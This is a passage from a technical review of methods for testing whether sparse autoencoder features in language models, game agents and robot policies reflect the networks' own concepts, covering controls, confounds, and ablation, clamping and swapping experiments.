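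For an agent, a simulator can supply the new examples. If a feature seems to represent "the object is between the fingers", the researcher can change the object's colour, the lighting and the position of the arm while keeping the object between the fingers. If the feature then stops firing, it fails the requirement that an explicitly held concept keep the same state across situations.

### Controls for a claim about an agent

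A claim that an agent has a selective feature for a concept needs at least the following controls:

| Control | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New episodes | Choose features on some episodes and score that fixed choice on others | The search picked lucky features |
| Shuffled labels | Exchange the labels of whole episodes and repeat the search | The search would find a match for almost any label |
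| Untrained agent | Feed it the trained agent's observations, train an autoencoder on its activations, and use the same labels | The feature comes from the input alone |
| Random dictionary | Repeat the search with a random encoder on the trained agent's activations | Any large set of directions would contain a match |
| New seeds | Retrain the autoencoder and repeat the search each time | The match depends on one training run |
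| Varied scenes | Change details that should not affect the concept | The feature fits only the recorded scenes |

The data should be split and shuffled by episode, because a feature that fires for 50 consecutive frames of one grasp has responded to one event. Ahmed and colleagues already recheck each match on separate episodes when they name robot features. A minimum firing count should likewise require firings in several episodes.

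The untrained agent should not generate its own episodes, because it would play badly and encounter different situations, so a difference in scores could reflect the episodes rather than the network. Random weights are also too weak a comparison for a robot policy that started from a pretrained vision-language model, which could recognise a bowl before it controlled an arm. To find out what the robot training added, the researcher should compare the policy with the pretrained model. For more specific questions of this kind, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparisons with partly trained networks and networks with only some blocks randomised.

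Tan and colleagues' agent could be compared in this way with its own earlier version after imitation training, which almost always chose a legal piece but did not yet choose buckets reliably. Feeding the final agent's episodes into that earlier version would show how much of the match to the final agent's bucket choices existed before reinforcement learning. If the earlier version scored just as well, the match could not be evidence of anything the agent learned from having its moves rejected.

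## Does a selective feature reflect the agent's own concept or a pattern in its data?

A feature can pass all of these controls and still be mislabelled. It may be stable and highly selective but respond to something that merely accompanies the concept in the recorded episodes. It may also reflect how the data is organised, whether or not the policy uses that organisation.

### Variables that occur together

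Suppose a robot trains at a table where the mug always stands on the left and the bowl on the right. Whenever the target is the mug, the target is also on the left, and the arm moves left to reach it. A feature that fires on exactly these steps matches all three labels perfectly. New episodes recorded at the same table won't separate them, but unusual scenes will:

| Scene | "Mug" | "Target on the left" | "Moving left" | "Mug on the left" |
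|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on left, arm moves left (training) | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Bowl on right, arm moves right (training) | – | – | – | – |
| Mug on right, arm moves right | Fires | – | – | – |
| Mug on left, arm starts further left and moves right | Fires | Fires | – | Fires |
| Bowl on left, arm moves left | – | Fires | Fires | – |

Each label predicts a different pattern over the last three scenes. Benchmarks in which a robot's target object is always in the same position contain no such scenes.

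A few unusual scenes in a large dataset will barely affect an overall score. Suppose that, in 1,000 steps, the target is a mug on the left at 490, a bowl on the right at 490, a mug on the right at ten, and a bowl on the left at ten. A feature that fires only when the target is a mug, and always does so, fires at 500 steps, and the target is on the left at 490 of them. If a researcher labels this feature "target on the left", its precision and recall are both 0.98, and Ahmed and colleagues require a precision of only 0.9. On the 20 steps with the unusual arrangements, the label's precision is zero, because the feature fires only when the target is on the right. Researchers should therefore score such cases separately.

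### Reasoning or the vocabulary of reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this confound in language models. Earlier studies had identified "reasoning features" by comparing how active each feature was on written step-by-step reasoning and on other text. But written reasoning also contains many words like "wait" and "therefore", and a feature that responds to those words would pass the same comparison.

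Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's *d*, the difference between a feature's average on reasoning and its average on web text, divided by the standard deviation. They kept the top 100 as candidates for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The average *d* was between 0.68 and 1.04, conventionally a medium to large difference, but activations on the two kinds of text still overlapped considerably. In one set of candidates, a random reasoning passage activated a feature more strongly than a random web passage only 67 per cent of the time.

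They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, usually three, into web passages. They tried eight ways of doing this and used whichever had the largest effect. In the 14 main combinations, 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates responded, counting effects as small as a *d* of 0.2. Between 23 and 66 per cent responded strongly, with a *d* of at least 0.8. In two older models from the Gemma 2 family, at most 8 per cent did. Shallow cues therefore explain many of the candidates, but the share varies widely between models.

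To test features that barely responded, a language model proposed a description of what each one detects, then wrote ordinary text that fitted the description and paraphrases of reasoning text that kept the meaning but changed the wording. None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues examined in the main combinations passed. For example, one feature fired on a first-person account of sharing 17 sweets between two children and on first-person instructions for assembling a bookshelf, but not on a paraphrase that did the same division without "I".

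The false alarms are weaker evidence than the misses. Working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf is arguably reasoning. A model can also misapply a concept it holds explicitly, so an inserted "therefore" might lead it to treat a passage as reasoning when it isn't. To distinguish that mistake from a feature that only responds to the word, a researcher would have to check whether later computation also treats the passage as reasoning.

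The misses are harder to explain away. About three-quarters of the features reached the target of three false alarms and three misses within two rounds, and by then the language model had written only ten paraphrases. A feature that fired on nine in ten paraphrases would miss three or more out of ten only about 7 per cent of the time. But the paraphrases were designed to cause misses, so it would be useful to run the same search on a feature with an undisputed meaning, such as one for French text.

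The choice of dataset also affected which features looked like reasoning features. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. We would expect this if many of the features reflected each dataset's typical wording. The study doesn't settle whether the models represent their own reasoning, because it had them read existing text. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread across many features.

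They offer a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might favour the cue. Suppose each reasoning activation contains a cue in one fixed direction, with strength 1, and a part that varies with the content. The varying part has about the same total size but is spread at random over 400 other directions, so its strength along each is typically about 0.05. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, the best code reduces every strength by 0.1 and sets anything smaller than 0.1 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9, but only about 1 per cent of the varying part's squared size survives. This result depends on the content being spread evenly over many directions. A concept such as "about to grasp" may well have its own direction, and would then survive as easily as the cue.

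### A network that draws giraffes

A comment in an online discussion of sparse autoencoders describes a hypothetical case where the data alone could produce a concept-like feature. A network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers interpret the request and convert it into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and the remaining layers draw whatever those numbers specify. An autoencoder trained on these later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". But the later layers only do geometry. Given suitable values for the fifty numbers, the later layers would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained no unicorns.

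The training objective favours this outcome for the same reason it can favour conjunctions of rule and shape. If a giraffe sets fifty variables to strength 1 each, and their directions are at right angles, a single feature for the whole combination cuts the total strength from 50 to about 7.1. But this assumes that the requests form clusters. If people asked for animals of every intermediate build, a "giraffe" feature would reconstruct most of the activations poorly.

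Strengthening the feature would not show whether the later layers use the category "giraffe". Adding the giraffe direction changes all fifty variables at once, so the drawing would look more like a giraffe either way. An unusual combination, such as a giraffe's neck on a horse's body, would be a better test, because a purely geometric network should draw it as readily as any other animal. The network in this example may still have the concept of a giraffe in its early layers, where it interprets the request, but it would be a mistake to attribute that concept to the later layers, which draw the animal.

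The best reply in the same discussion is that the example has too few tasks. A large language model does a huge number of things but only a few at a time, and its autoencoder has a limited number of features to cover them all. Using 1,000 features for individual animals would leave fewer for everything else, so the autoencoder may do better with fifty reusable ones. Even on this view, an autoencoder with a big dictionary and only one task would behave as the argument predicts.

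Small game-playing agents are close to that bad case. Tan and colleagues' agent plays only one game, but its dictionary has thousands of features. The dictionary has little need to limit how many it uses, so a feature for a particular combination of rule, shape and bucket is weak evidence that the agent treats the combination as a unit. The reply applies better to robot policies built on large pretrained models, although a few hundred episodes of similar tasks may use little of what those models can do.

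### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue more generally against decomposing activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which concisely describe a layer's activation values, from features of the model, which simply describe how its parts compute. An autoencoder trained on a single layer receives only the activation values, so it will tend to find features of the activations.

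In one example, a network takes two inputs, *x* and *y*. Every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the inputs as unrelated. Its activations will still follow a version of the curve, and a researcher could mistake this curve for something the network has learned.

An autoencoder could also miss the variable that the network uses. Suppose a layer of ten ReLU units helps compute *x*². The next layer adds up their activations with fixed weights, so it uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space. As *x* changes, the activations trace a curve, which an autoencoder would probably divide into short stretches. A feature for "*x* is between 2 and 3" would be selective and easy to label, but the network wouldn't use it. The dictionary might not contain the direction for *x*² at all, because only the next layer's weights distinguish it from other directions.

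These examples show that the two sets of features can differ, but not how often. Training pushes a network to form variables for patterns that improve its performance, so the two sets should overlap a good deal. When a commenter suggested that a method could discover separable variables such as colour and shape from the activations alone, one of the authors replied that the network might not use the separation even where it exists, and also agreed that the argument is not conclusive.

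Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest using information from several layers, from gradients or from the weights, but they doubt that the basic version of any public technique handles all their examples. Tan and colleagues' action-prediction term is a modest step toward using such information.

### Whose activations are they?

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took features from a different network than the agent they studied. They trained a language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. They then passed transcripts of its games to another model, Gemma 3 27B, and decomposed Gemma's activations with a pretrained autoencoder of about 262,000 features.

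The features therefore describe the transcripts as Gemma processes them, not the policy. If a person had typed the same transcripts, Gemma's activations would have been the same. Yan, Yu and colleagues are open about this and call the method "data-centric", but a reader who sees only the claim that sparse features reveal what an agent learned could easily think the features describe the policy.

The method did find changes in behaviour. The agent played France, and a group of features for Napoleon and imperial titles became more active over training, while a simple count of related keywords also rose. Other features detected duplicate messages, which the agent had a reason to send because each one earned a small reward. The agent also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A text search confirmed both patterns. A feature for correctly ending a phase of the game differed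 between this training run and a failed one from about the sixth batch, three batches before their rewards diverged.

None of this requires the agent to represent itself as Napoleon or to have a variable for the message reward. The same limit applies to a test in which Yan, Yu and colleagues added ten of the discovered behaviours to an untrained agent's instructions. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report *p* = 0.006, but that value fits 20 games per condition, and they describe only ten games per condition. With ten, the published averages and spreads give a *p* just above 0.05, if the spreads are standard deviations. A clearer improvement would show that the behaviours help in the game, but not how the trained agent produces them. To study that, researchers would need to record Qwen's own activations while it plays.

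### How dictionary size changes the concepts

Even when the activations come from the policy, the researcher chooses how finely to divide them. A larger dictionary often splits a feature into narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* describes an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". This kind of split is fairly harmless, because a researcher can find both features and combine them.

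Absorption is more misleading. The same study found a "starts with S" feature with an F1 of 0.81 that did not fire on the word "short". A separate "short" feature fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part, so the model was still using that information even though the "starts with S" feature was off. In a robot policy, a "gripper about to close" feature might likewise not fire on mugs because a "grasping the mug" feature had absorbed it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the policy handles mugs differently.

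The researcher's settings influence these errors. In the first-letter tests, autoencoders with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders, but it occurred in every autoencoder tested, so tuning these settings is unlikely to remove it.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some dictionary size yields a complete list of basic features. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. They then added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction. Features that improved it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary,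 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

Larger dictionaries were more complete, but many of their features were combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each feature direction in a 49,152-feature dictionary from a few simpler directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from exact.

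Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task. This is sensible for building a detector, but features that depend on the researcher's choice of size are weaker evidence of the agent's own concepts. For example, a small dictionary might have a feature for "grasping" where a larger one has "grasping the mug" and "grasping the bowl". Both dictionaries are consistent with a policy that uses the general category, the specific ones, or separate variables for the action and the object.

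### Weak and strong feature hypotheses

In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes the weak claim that networks represent many of their variables as directions in activation space from the strong claim that they represent all, or nearly all, of them this way. Researchers often conflate the two. If the strong claim is true and every direction has a meaning that a person can state, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network's whole computation.

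There is good evidence for the weak claim. In the Sokoban network, for example, editing a direction that represents where the boxes will go often changed the agent's play to match. One argument for the strong claim is that researchers keep finding new features when they train larger dictionaries. Language models can also state many facts for which nobody has found a feature, which suggests that there are more to find. But as Smith points out, that inference assumes that a model needs a direction for each fact it can state.

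Finding more features doesn't necessarily explain a model better. With enough of them, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every example in its data, which would explain nothing. Smith also revives Dennett's point that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't represent explicitly. For example, when the chess program AlphaZero chooses one move over another after a deep search, there may be no single state that contains the reason. The strong claim that directions can describe every important mechanism is at least easy to refute, since one exception would count against it.

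A claim that one feature is the agent's concept needs only the weak hypothesis and evidence that the policy uses that feature. Researchers need the strong hypothesis if they want to treat a list of labelled features as everything the agent represents. Even if the strong hypothesis were true, some features might be very hard to label. Smith's example is a variable that counts the repetitions of an internal procedure. A robot that gives up after three failed grasps might keep a similar count, and a researcher who labelled features by looking at camera images could easily dismiss the count as meaningless.

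## How can one test whether the agent uses a feature as a concept?

A feature can match a concept in every recorded episode and still have no effect on the agent's decisions. To find out whether later layers use the feature, an experimenter has to change its value while the policy runs and see whether the policy acts differently. Ablation sets the feature to zero, clamping fixes it at a chosen value, and swapping gives it the value it had in another situation.

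All three methods edit the activation in the same way. The decoder adds up directions, so changing feature *i* from its current value *z*ᵢ to a new value *a* moves the reconstruction by (*a* − *z*ᵢ)**d**ᵢ. The experimenter can add this difference to the original activation:

**h′** = **h** + (*a* − *z*ᵢ) **d**ᵢ

Editing the original activation directly keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the policy instead receives an edited reconstruction, the reconstruction error also affects its behaviour. In Grant and colleagues' robot policy, almost every run failed even with unedited reconstructions. An experimenter who uses reconstructions should therefore compare the edited one with the unedited one, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues did in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026).

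### Ablation

With *a* = 0, the edit subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

**h′** = **h** − *z*ᵢ **d**ᵢ

If a "gripper about to close" feature fires at strength 2, the experimenter subtracts 2**d**ᵢ to set the feature to zero. The edit does nothing at steps where the feature is off, so only the steps where it fires count as a test. Some experimenters set the feature to its average value instead. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both on units in an image classifier and found that the average did more damage. For an SAE feature, zero is the natural choice because most features are zero most of the time.

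If ablating a feature changes behaviour, the policy depends on that feature in those situations, but the feature may not represent what its label says. A large effect is not evidence of general concepts either. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and ablation harmed these networks' performance more than that of networks trained on correct labels. The kind of failure is more informative than its size. For example, a robot without its "about to close" feature should still reach the object but fail to grasp it. If it wanders off instead, the label is probably wrong.

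If nothing changes, the policy may not use the feature, or other features may carry the same information.

Removing anything from a network can lower its performance, so ablation needs controls. The experimenter should also remove other features that fire about as often and as strongly, and subtract random directions of the same length. Hoang and colleagues used matched features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model has to find a pair among distractors and give its label. Removing nine features from a TopK autoencoder cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine matched features left it at 93.6 per cent on average over 20 trials. In a copying task with a ReLU autoencoder, removing the selected features lowered accuracy only to 95.7 per cent, and removing matched features lowered it to 98.3 per cent.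 Removing any similar features would therefore account for about two-fifths of that small drop.

The nine features clearly matter for the labelling task. But Hoang and colleagues chose features that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples, whatever the right answer was, so whether one fires is a poor guide to the correct label. The features may help the model look up the label, or they may only mark where an answer is due.

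### Clamping

Clamping sets *a* in the general formula to a value the experimenter chooses, often the feature's highest recorded value or a multiple of it. A common variant adds a fixed amount of **d**ᵢ regardless of the feature's current value. Researchers call both methods steering.

A positive result shows that raising the feature is enough to produce the behaviour in that situation. Clamping can also test whether the agent acts on a feature when it misrepresents the scene. If an experimenter switches on the feature for "the object is between the fingers" while the gripper is empty, and the robot lifts its arm and moves the empty gripper to the box, the robot is acting on the feature and not on the scene. A negative result may mean that the policy doesn't use the feature, but the experimenter may also have picked the wrong clamping strength, token or layer.

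Random directions are an essential control here, because a strong enough push in almost any direction can change a decision. Suppose the gripper closes when a score **w**·**h** exceeds a threshold, and **w** and **d** both have length 1. Adding α**d** to the activation changes the score by

α(**w**·**d**) = α cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two directions. In a layer with 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/16 with **w**, positive or negative. If a push of length 1 along **w** closes the gripper, a push of length 16 along a typical random direction with a positive cosine will close it too. The experimenter should therefore try several strengths and check that the feature works at strengths where random directions of equal length do not.

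Random directions may be too weak a baseline, since later layers may hardly respond to directions along which activations rarely vary. Comparing the feature with other features is a harder test, especially if they fire at about the same time, as "arm moving down" might.

### Swapping

To swap a feature, the experimenter runs the policy in situation B, records the feature's value, and then uses that value in situation A:

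**h′**(A) = **h**(A) + (*z*ᵢ(B) − *z*ᵢ(A)) **d**ᵢ

The feature then has a value the network itself produced. Hoang and colleagues use a language-model test of this kind called RAVEL, which transfers feature values from a sentence about Tokyo to the same sentence about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's language or continent.

It is better to choose situations A and B so that the transferred concept calls for an action in A that the agent did not take in B, as in the swap proposed for the hidden-rule game. If the robot closes its gripper in B and would also have to close it in A under B's value of the concept, a feature that carries only the command "close" would pass the test. If the two actions differ and the agent takes the one that suits A under B's value of the concept, this is better evidence for the concept than an ablation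 or a clamp usually gives.

A failed swap of one feature is weak evidence against the concept, because the concept may be spread over many features. For the RAVEL test, Hoang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of features that can transfer a city's country. The search selected 2,828 of the about 65,000 features in a TopK dictionary, and 12,900 in a ReLU dictionary of the same size. Swapping a fifth of the features, as in the ReLU case, is close to replacing the whole activation. Researchers also replace whole activations deliberately, notably in robot policies, and call this activation injection.

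One control is to swap the feature's values between two situations where the concept is the same. Behaviour should not change, even if the objects or colours differ. The experimenter should also swap other features that differ about as much between A and B, and add random vectors of length |*z*ᵢ(B) − *z*ᵢ(A)|.

### The dispute over selective units

Researchers studying image classifiers argued over ablation for years before sparse autoencoders became common. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for one class of image, using a formula with the same form as the selectivity score for features, but comparing the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most with its average over all other classes. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured the damage. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage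 was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. Their network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. With 365 equally common categories, a 23-point fall in one lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that a unit's selectivity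 poorly predicted how much its removal lowered overall accuracy. However, removing more selective units caused larger falls in accuracy on whichever class was most affected.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to relying on single-unit ablation at all. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to become selective in the first place. They trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

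*L* = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity. With a moderate penalty, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, another set of photographs, rose from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. In a CIFAR-10 network, the penalty could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing accuracy, or by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy.

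A network could avoid the penalty by moving its class information from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the most selective combinations, and found that these had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they had hardly changed. So a network can have selective directions near its output even when training suppresses selectivity in its units.

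*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found that selective units play a role at the start of training in a larger network. Suppressing selectivity from the start harmed the final network, but suppressing it from the fifth pass through the data onwards made little difference. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last block of layers did more harm than removing random ones.

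The dispute showed that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much a network's average performance depends on it, and that the average can hide a severe loss of accuracy on particular classes. Networks can also perform well with much less selective units, so a concept need not have a unit of its own. The dispute did not settle how much selectivity for simpler features such as curves matters, because Morcos and colleagues measured only selectivity for whole classes. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) suggest the more specific prediction that removing a curve-selective unit should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity.

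If an agent's grasp slips in only 2 per cent of episodes, ablating a "grasp has slipped" feature could prevent every recovery and still lower the success rate by at most 2 percentage points. An experimenter who looked only at overall success might conclude that the agent does not use the feature.

### Interpretable features often steer poorly

Studies of sparse autoencoders have found a similar gap between what a feature responds to and what it does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They scored interpretability by whether a language model could predict when a feature fires from its description. They scored steering by having another model rate how well the steered text expressed the concept and followed the instructions, and how fluent it was.

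The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next word, the correlation fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

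These figures compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show how well one feature's description predicts that feature's effects. For each autoencoder, Wang and colleagues kept the group of features that steered best, which may have evened out differences between autoencoders. Even with this selection, the average steering scores for the three models were between 0.29 and 0.40 out of 2.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and used them to analyse two language models with several types of autoencoder. Most features carried information about at most one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. On this evidence, one would expect steering a feature to change only its own concept.

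For each concept, they chose the feature with the most influence on it, clamped that feature at five times its highest recorded value, and used probes on the last layer to measure what changed. The target concept usually moved in the intended direction, but unrelated concepts moved as well. They divided the change in the target by the total change in unrelated concepts. For the ReLU autoencoders, this ratio averaged 0.30 in the smaller model and 0.25 in the larger one. At 0.30, the unrelated changes add up to more than three times the intended one, but they are spread over seven to nine labels, such as "past tense" or "science", so a typical unrelated label shifts a third to a half as much as the target.

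When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Features can therefore act independently of each other even when each affects several concepts. However, the clamp was very strong, and a weaker one might have caused fewer side effects.

Hoang and colleagues tested whether removing the same feature has the same effect in different contexts. For each context, they recorded how removing it changed the model's scores for every possible next token, then checked whether these changes pointed in a common direction. Of 239 features selected for tasks such as copying and following rules given in the prompt, only three had effects in a consistent direction. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and 159 fitted none of the patterns they tested for. Features for a city's country more often had effects confined to a few directions, but a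 single consistent direction was rare there too.

A feature whose effect varies with context is harder to use for steering, but the variation is not evidence against its being a concept. A feature that helps copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, and a feature for a hidden rule should make a different bucket more likely for each shape. A feature that always makes the same output more likely may only be part of how the agent produces that output. But random interference would also produce varied effects, so an experimenter has to predict the effect the concept should have in each context and check whether it occurs.

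### How steering can mislead

A feature may drive an action without representing a concept. Suppose a feature fires whenever the object is between the fingers, and clamping the feature closes the gripper. The feature could represent the object's position, but it could also be only the command to close, since a competent robot gives that command at just those moments. Arad and colleagues, cited by Mueller and colleagues, found that the features that best detect a concept in a language model's input are often different from those that best promote it in the output.

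A large clamp can also push the network outside the range it was trained on. Morcos and colleagues note that fixing a unit at a value it almost never takes would probably harm performance drastically. Clamping a feature at five times its maximum may activate later units that would never normally respond to it, so the result may reveal little about how the network uses the feature. Swapping avoids extreme values of a single feature but can still create impossible combinations. For example, the edited activation might indicate both that the object is between the fingers and that the gripper is a metre above the table, which never happened in training.

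Ablation can also miss a feature that the policy uses, because other parts of the network may compensate. If two features both signal a slipped grasp and a later layer responds when either one fires, removing one has no effect, although the policy uses both. Leavitt and Morcos make this point about redundant units. The experimenter can look for such features by removing them in groups. Zhou and colleagues did this in a network that classifies photographs. Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect.

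A policy can also rebuild a state that the experimenter removes, because it receives a new camera image at every time step. The experimenter therefore needs to repeat the ablation at every step, or measure only the action immediately after a single ablation.

### Opening a wall in a maze

Maze-solving networks allow an unusually clear test because anyone can work out the consequences of changing one fact about a maze. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies two small six-layer transformers trained to solve mazes described in text. The input lists every pair of connected squares, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the exit. The network writes out the path square by square. The two networks, nicknamed Terry and Stan, differ in how they encode each token's position, and they solved 94.3 and 96.6 per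 cent of mazes respectively.

Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer and looked for features that indicated, at a semicolon, which connection the text had just listed. Both networks, Terry and Stan, had one such feature for each connection, and Stan also had a general feature shared across all connections. In both networks, parts of the first layer copy information about the two connected squares to the semicolon. For Stan, the researchers calculated from the network's weights which direction this copying should produce for each connection, and the results agreed closely with the autoencoder's directions. This agreement is good evidence that the features belong to the network and are not just a convenient way to divide up its activations.

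To add a connection, they set its feature at every semicolon in the input to its highest value in a small sample of data. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. In one example, they switched on the feature for a connection that the maze did not have, and Terry followed this altered internal state and wrote a path through the wall.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. There are at least two other possible explanations. When the experimenter removes a connection, its two squares are still in the input text, where later layers can read them again. The two edits also differ in size. Removing a connection changes one activation, because a real connection activates its feature at one semicolon. The experimenter adds a connection at every semicolon,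 and one of their example mazes has about 35. Adding the feature at just one semicolon would make the comparison fairer.

For Stan, adding a connection worked in 35 per cent of cases, and removing one always failed. The removal tests required inputs with more connections than Stan had seen in training, and Stan can't solve such mazes even without an edit, so these failures are not evidence about its features. The successful additions show that Stan could sometimes plan with an extra connection in its activations, even though it failed when the text itself listed too many.

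### Changing everything that depends on the concept

A new path through a wall is already better evidence than a single changed action, because the network has to fit the opening into a whole route. As with the different shapes in the hidden-rule game, a full test applies the same edit to different tasks. Suppose a wall separates squares A and B, and the experimenter switches on a feature that might mean "A and B are connected":

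| Task | If the feature means "A and B are connected" | If the feature only favours "B" as the next square |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest route would cross from A to B | Crosses from A to B | Crosses from A to B |
| Shortest route would cross from B to A | Crosses from B to A | Doesn't cross from B to A |
| An opening would not shorten the route | No change | May try to go to B |

The third task matters as much as the second, because changing a concept should not affect anything that doesn't depend on it. Spies and colleagues tested each connection on 200 examples, so a simple preference for one square is unlikely to explain frequent success. Reporting results separately for the three kinds of task would be a stricter test.

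For an agent that acts over time, the experimenter also has to separate the direct effects of an edit from its indirect effects. If a clamped feature merely slows a robot's arm, the later camera images change, which may change every later action. The experimenter can play back the same recorded images with and without the edit and compare the actions that the policy proposes. Any difference then comes from the edit's effect inside the network.

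Such tests could also be scored with analogues of precision and recall, the measures used to label features. The experimenter lists in advance which behaviours should change and which should not. Recall is then the share of expected changes that occur, and precision is the share of observed changes that were expected. For example, if a robot with an empty gripper "believes" it is holding a block, it should lift its arm, move to the box for blocks and open its fingers there. A feature that only closes the fingers would produce none of these changes, and one that sends the robot to the wrong box would change more than whether the robot "believes" it is holding something.

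## Do robot policies act on task concepts or replay learned movements?

A robot arm that puts a can of soup into a basket might be aiming for the basket or repeating a movement that always ended there in training. The two look the same until someone moves the basket. Grant and colleagues describe a policy that places the soup correctly on command but puts it on the floor after they move the basket five centimetres to the left.

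The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a model pretrained on images and text and then trained further on recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, outputs each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. In π0.5, a backbone called PaliGemma processes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller network called the action expert uses flow matching to refine random noise into a sequence of movements over ten steps.

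π0.5 succeeds in more than 90 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which moving the objects cut its success rate to between 8 and 38 per cent. In their own runs of one task, π0.5 failed on 25 consecutive random seeds but succeeded on 23 of 25 in one neighbouring range and 20 of 25 in the other. If a policy stores only movements, its benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it will do when the table is set up differently.

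### General and memorised features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) concluded that most features in VLA models are memorised. These features fire for one episode, one scene or a narrow variant of a task. A general feature fires for the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many episodes.

They averaged the activations of all tokens at each time step, most of them image patches, and trained a TopK autoencoder on the averages. For each feature, they then calculated four measures:

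- **Coverage** (*c*) is the share of episodes in which the feature fires at least once.
- **Onset count** (*o*) is how often the feature switches on per episode, averaged over the episodes in which it fires.
- **Strength** (*a*) is the feature's highest activation in an episode, averaged over the same episodes.
- **Run length** (*l*) is how long each firing lasts, as a fraction of the episode.

They labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a logistic classifier to them. For LIBERO, the result was

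*P*(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89*o* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*a* − 0.36*l*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). They fitted another classifier for DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings from many different places. The table gives the totals over all the layers they examined in π0.5's backbone and in OpenVLA:

| Policy and training data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
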